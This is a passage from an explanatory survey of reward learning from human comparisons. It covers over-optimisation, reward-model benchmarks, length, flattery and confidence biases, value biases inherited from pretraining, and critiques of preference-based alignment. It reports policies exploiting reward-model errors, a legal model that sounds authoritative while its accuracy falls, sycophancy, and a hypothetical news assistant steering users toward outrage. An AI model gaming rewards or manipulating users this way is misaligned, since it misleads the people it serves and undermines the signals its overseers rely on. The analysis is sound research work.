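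A person watching the spinning arm would have rated it poorly at once. The main experiments collected no such ratings, because all the comparisons were made before the agent started training. The 2017 training loop, which keeps collecting comparisons as the policy changes, can catch such errors if somebody sees the new behaviour and can tell that it is wrong. More comparisons of the old behaviour may not help. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Any number of comparisons from such levels would fit a reward for running right just as well as a reward for getting the coin.

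### Why a small average error is not enough

A nearly correct learned reward can lead to the worst behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot spends each run in one of three rooms. Cleaning the dirty kitchen has a true reward of 1, while the hall and a cupboard are already clean and have a reward of 0. In the recorded runs, the robot chose the kitchen 50% of the time, the hall 49.9% and the cupboard 0.1%. The learned reward is correct for the kitchen and the hall, but it gives the cupboard 2.

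The average error over the recorded runs is 0.001 × 2, or 0.002. Only about one pair of runs in 500 involves the cupboard, so the model can predict about 99.8% of the choices people make without error. But an agent that maximises the learned reward goes to the cupboard every time. Its true reward is 0, the lowest possible, and the average error over its own runs is 2, which is 1,000 times the average over the recorded runs.

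Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If the data cover every state and action, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But how small it must be depends on the data, and for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a very bad policy. In the example, an average error below 0.001 would keep the cupboard from looking better than the kitchen. If the robot had visited the cupboard once in a million runs, the error would have to be below 0.000001.

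*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the same two parts for language models. Its upper bound on the error combines the reward model's error on its training data with an amplification factor, which grows as the policy produces more replies that were rare in that data. A developer can measure the reward model's training error before training the policy, but the amplification factor depends on which replies the trained policy produces.

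The usual safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength λ on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy π₀, the best policy chooses each room with probability

$$\pi(\text{room}) \propto \pi_0(\text{room})\, e^{\hat{r}(\text{room})/\lambda}$$

If the robot starts with the recorded mixture of rooms, weakening the penalty has the following effect.

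| Strength of penalty (λ) | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The penalty works here if somebody sets it well, but the learned reward can't be used to decide where to stop, because it rises all the way down the table. Fluri and colleagues show that even with this kind of penalty, a learned reward with low error can still lead to bad behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case with three chatbot replies, where the least acceptable reply makes up 2% of the data and gets the highest learned reward.

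It also matters whether the program learns from a fixed dataset. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods which train a policy directly on recorded comparisons need data covering whatever any policy might do. Methods that generate new replies during training need data covering only what the best policy does, but a developer can't check this weaker requirement without knowing the best policy.

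### Over-optimisation

The rise and fall in the table's last column is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it in language models, and later studies followed its approach. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised replies against the smaller models and scored the replies with the gold model.

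One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n replies and the reward model picks its favourite. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve.

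Random noise alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the learned score is the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing replies with high learned scores selects partly for noise but still raises the gold score on average. The gold score falls only if the errors favour particular kinds of reply.

Optimisation does not always end up reducing true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds. For example, a reward that is 5 points too high for every reply is inaccurate, but it does not change which of several replies scores highest.

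The problem also occurs without a reward model trained on comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the score on a separate, harder benchmark peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used in training kept rising to 72%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline in these methods can begin before training has gone through the data once.

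Gao and colleagues had not found a simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The argument assumes that the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of n draws then lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Since M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies, log M limits how good a reply the data can identify. The limit K restricts how strongly the policy can favour that reply, so developers should let K grow in step with log M. A lower K wastes data, while a higher one risks letting the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

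The experiments testing the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the possible improvement by only about 40%. But its derivation assumes that comparisons give no information about replies outside the data, whereas a neural network may generalise to them. As in the 2022 experiments, a larger model stood in for people.

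### What benchmarks of language reward models measure

Training a language model with every candidate reward model would be expensive, so developers compare reward models on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. In most areas, a reward model has to score one good reply above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. The best model in the paper's table averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

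By early 2026, many models had very similar scores. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the benchmark's prompts into pairs, so that guessing gets 50%. Leading general-purpose language models picked the better reply 90% to 93% of the time.

Malik and colleagues favoured questions where one answer is objectively better, so these figures mostly measure whether a model can recognise good answers. Predicting people's choices is harder. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena users. With ties excluded, the best dedicated reward model matched 66.6% of the votes, and a combination of several language models matched 68.6%. In Lai and colleagues' tests on these votes, leading models matched 63% to 70%. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2 (92.0% against 90.1%)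 but matched fewer votes (62.7% against 69.8%).

It is unclear how much higher the figure for votes could go. Users disagree with one another, and most pairs of replies get a single vote, so even a perfect model of the average user would mispredict many votes.

### From a benchmark score to a trained model

How well a benchmark score predicts the trained model's quality depends on how developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies to questions from several tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the replies they chose. This use resembles the benchmark, because in both the reward model picks from a fixed set of replies.

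Benchmark scores were much less closely related to the quality of the trained language model when reinforcement learning was used. The researchers trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores were associated with worse results, but among reward models built on the same starting model as the language model, any score from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same quality. Reward models built on a different starting model often failed to improve the language model, even with top benchmark scores. The researchers advise developers to train their own reward model using a leading model's recipe rather than download the leading model itself.

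Frick and colleagues tuned nine copies of the same language model, each with a different leading reward model, then collected 12,190 blind votes from people on the copies and some untuned models. The best copy scored 1216 on a scale like chess ratings, against 1178 for the untuned original, which means people would prefer its reply about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though the differences were within the margin of error. A reward model's agreement with human votes was the best predictor of its copy's final rating, with a correlation of up to 0.80, while scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated negatively with that rating. The experiment covered only nine reward models and used direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of replies, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors than reinforcement learning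 does.

Lai and colleagues found that two reward models with similar benchmark scores had very different effects when used for training. The models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, are language models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply. They scored 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and were about as close on two other benchmarks. When each was used to train the same language model, the learned reward rose steadily in both cases, but the trained model's measured quality kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

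The reasons reward models generate for their choices may explain the difference. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. A reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is the reply's bullet points. Lai and colleagues judged the reasons unsound for 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices on RewardBench 2 and 20% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy trained with a reward model that favors bullet points can learn to add them instead of sympathy.

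Across the researchers' reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with the trained policy's quality, while the share of choices that were right for sound reasons correlated at 0.92. These correlations come from a handful of related models, several of which the researchers had trained to give better reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether others matched them, so its own very low rate of unsound reasons is little evidence that it reasons soundly. A model's written reason also may not be what caused its choice. Even so, the result fits the robot experiments, where a reward model could be right about nearly every test pair by relying on a feature that later misled the agent.

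Benchmarks built for a particular use may better predict how well a reward model works in that use, but the evidence is thin. In counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 between scores on its own benchmark and the quality of selected replies, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. It measured quality by similarity to a counsellor's reply, but a client might prefer a different reply. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgements tailored to individual users, also reports that its scores correlate more strongly with the trained policy's quality than those of other benchmarks.

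### Length, confidence and agreement

A chatbot may be long-winded or flatter its users because labellers liked such replies, or because the reward model exaggerated a weak pattern in their choices. Better labelling instructions can address what labellers reward, but correcting the reward model's exaggeration requires different training or data.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features of replies: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made pairs of replies in which one version exaggerated a single feature. Reward models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time, and their preferences differed from people's in about 40% of cases. In training data, the features had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) but a positive one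 with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36). Because these figures are averages over the five features, people may still like one of them.

There is good reason to suspect that the learning process contributes to reward models' bias toward length. Frick and colleagues tested a baseline that prefers longer replies, and it picked the correct answer in 46% of pairs overall and 31% of programming pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. These constrained models may use length because it is easier to learn than quality.

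A bias towards confidence probably comes from both labellers and reward models. As Lang and Forré noted, people with little time or expertise can overrate a language model's work. But Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured replies stating high confidence whether or not the replies were good. Training can greatly exaggerate such surface features. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on a proxy reward for legal reasoning gave answers that were on average 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. This shows how well a policy can learn to sound right while getting worse, but not that labellers prefer lawyerly prose.

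Agreement with the user is the clearest case where people contribute to the problem. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that labellers were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. People and reward models both sometimes chose a well-written reply that endorsed the user's mistake over a correct one. A reward model that predicts those choices perfectly will still train a language model to flatter users.

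Some learned preferences seem to be accidental. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

### Values from before the comparisons

A language reward model starts as a language model already trained on large amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this starting point affects what the model rewards. The researchers had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

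The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was medium-sized and was already present in the language models before they became reward models.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical settings to see whether more human data would remove the differences. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed in the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, the gap largely closed only at about 100,000. Even then, models based on Qwen still differed from the other two. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly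 after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve parts of the original language model.

This is expected when comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Few labellers compare "love" with "freedom", so the network's ranking of the two comes mostly from its earlier training. The effect need not be harmful, since nobody has shown that one ranking is closer to people's values than the other. But a developer who chooses a base model for its speed or cost is also choosing some of the values in the reward. The study scored very short answers and did not train chatbots on the rewards, so it doesn't show how much a user would notice.

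### Do choices reveal values at all?

Even a reward model that had none of these faults and predicted every choice correctly for the right reasons might not have learned what people value. That depends on how choices relate to values, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the relation is much looser than the field assumes.

One of their objections is that a preference leaves out the meaning of the value behind it. Two people may choose the same reply to a grieving user, one because it is kind and the other because it is short, yet they would disagree about a long, kind reply. Concepts such as kindness and dignity both describe and evaluate an action, and people use them to decide what to do in new situations. A ranking of past cases records people's judgments but not the concepts they used to make them.

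They also argue that some values can't be measured on one scale. Philosophers often illustrate this with someone who can't rank life as a lawyer against life as a musician. If the two were equal to that person, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would decide the choice, but it doesn't. A reward model can't capture this. It gives each career a number, and when the numbers are equal, the smallest bonus for the lawyer makes an agent choose law every time. Letting people decline to compare the two would record the difficulty, but a single reward could not represent it.

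Preferences can also be consistent without being worth satisfying, as a bully's may be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Such standards may require an assistant, like a doctor, to do something other than what gets the most approval.

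A different objection is that a system can change the preferences it learns from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes the person's current preferences in the description of the world, so the agent's actions can alter them. Suppose a news assistant can offer balanced reports or outrage for 100 days. At first, the user rates a day of balanced news 5 and a day of outrage 2. A week of outrage changes the user's tastes, and the ratings become 3 and 8.

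| Whose ratings count? | 100 days of balanced news | 100 days of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| The user's on each day | 500 | 758 |
| The original user's | 500 | 200 |
| The changed user's | 300 | 800 |

A system that maximises approval as the user gives it will choose outrage, even if its reward model is correct every day. Counting only the ratings the user would have given at the start prevents this, but the same rule would also stop a music teacher from helping a pupil to love something they now find dull. Carroll and colleagues examine eight ways to define the right goal when preferences can change, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. More comparisons can't settle which definition is right, because the user would sincerely answer differently before and after the change.

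The best defence of relying on preferences treats them as evidence of what matters rather than as what matters in itself. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson make this argument about economics. They argue that getting what one prefers is not the same as being well off, but that people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them when they are concerned with their own benefit and are good judges of it. Similarly, a doctor uses a patient's report of pain as evidence of an injury, even though the report can mislead.

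Comparisons of robot clips often meet such conditions. Anyone can see whether a robot has landed a backflip, the viewer has no reason to misreport it, and watching doesn't change what a backflip is. People's choices can also train a robot better than an expert's reward formula. In a 2017 experiment, a four-legged robot called Ant learned better from people's answers than from a scripted teacher's. The alternatives to preferences also depend on human judgement. If the people affected by an assistant negotiate its standards, somebody has to ask them which standards they accept and whether a given reply meets them, and side-by-side comparison is a reasonable way to do that.

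The defence is weaker where people can't see the consequences or where the system shapes their judgement. A labeller comparing two pieces of financial advice may not know which will leave the customer better off, and a user who has talked to a flattering chatbot for months is no longer an independent judge of it. Knowing whether people endorse their choices on reflection would be most informative in these cases. Researchers could test this by training a system on people's quick choices, letting the same people live with the results, showing them what followed, and asking whether they stand by their original answers. Among these studies, the blind votes that Frick and colleagues collected come closest to this test, but each vote is another quick choice between two replies.
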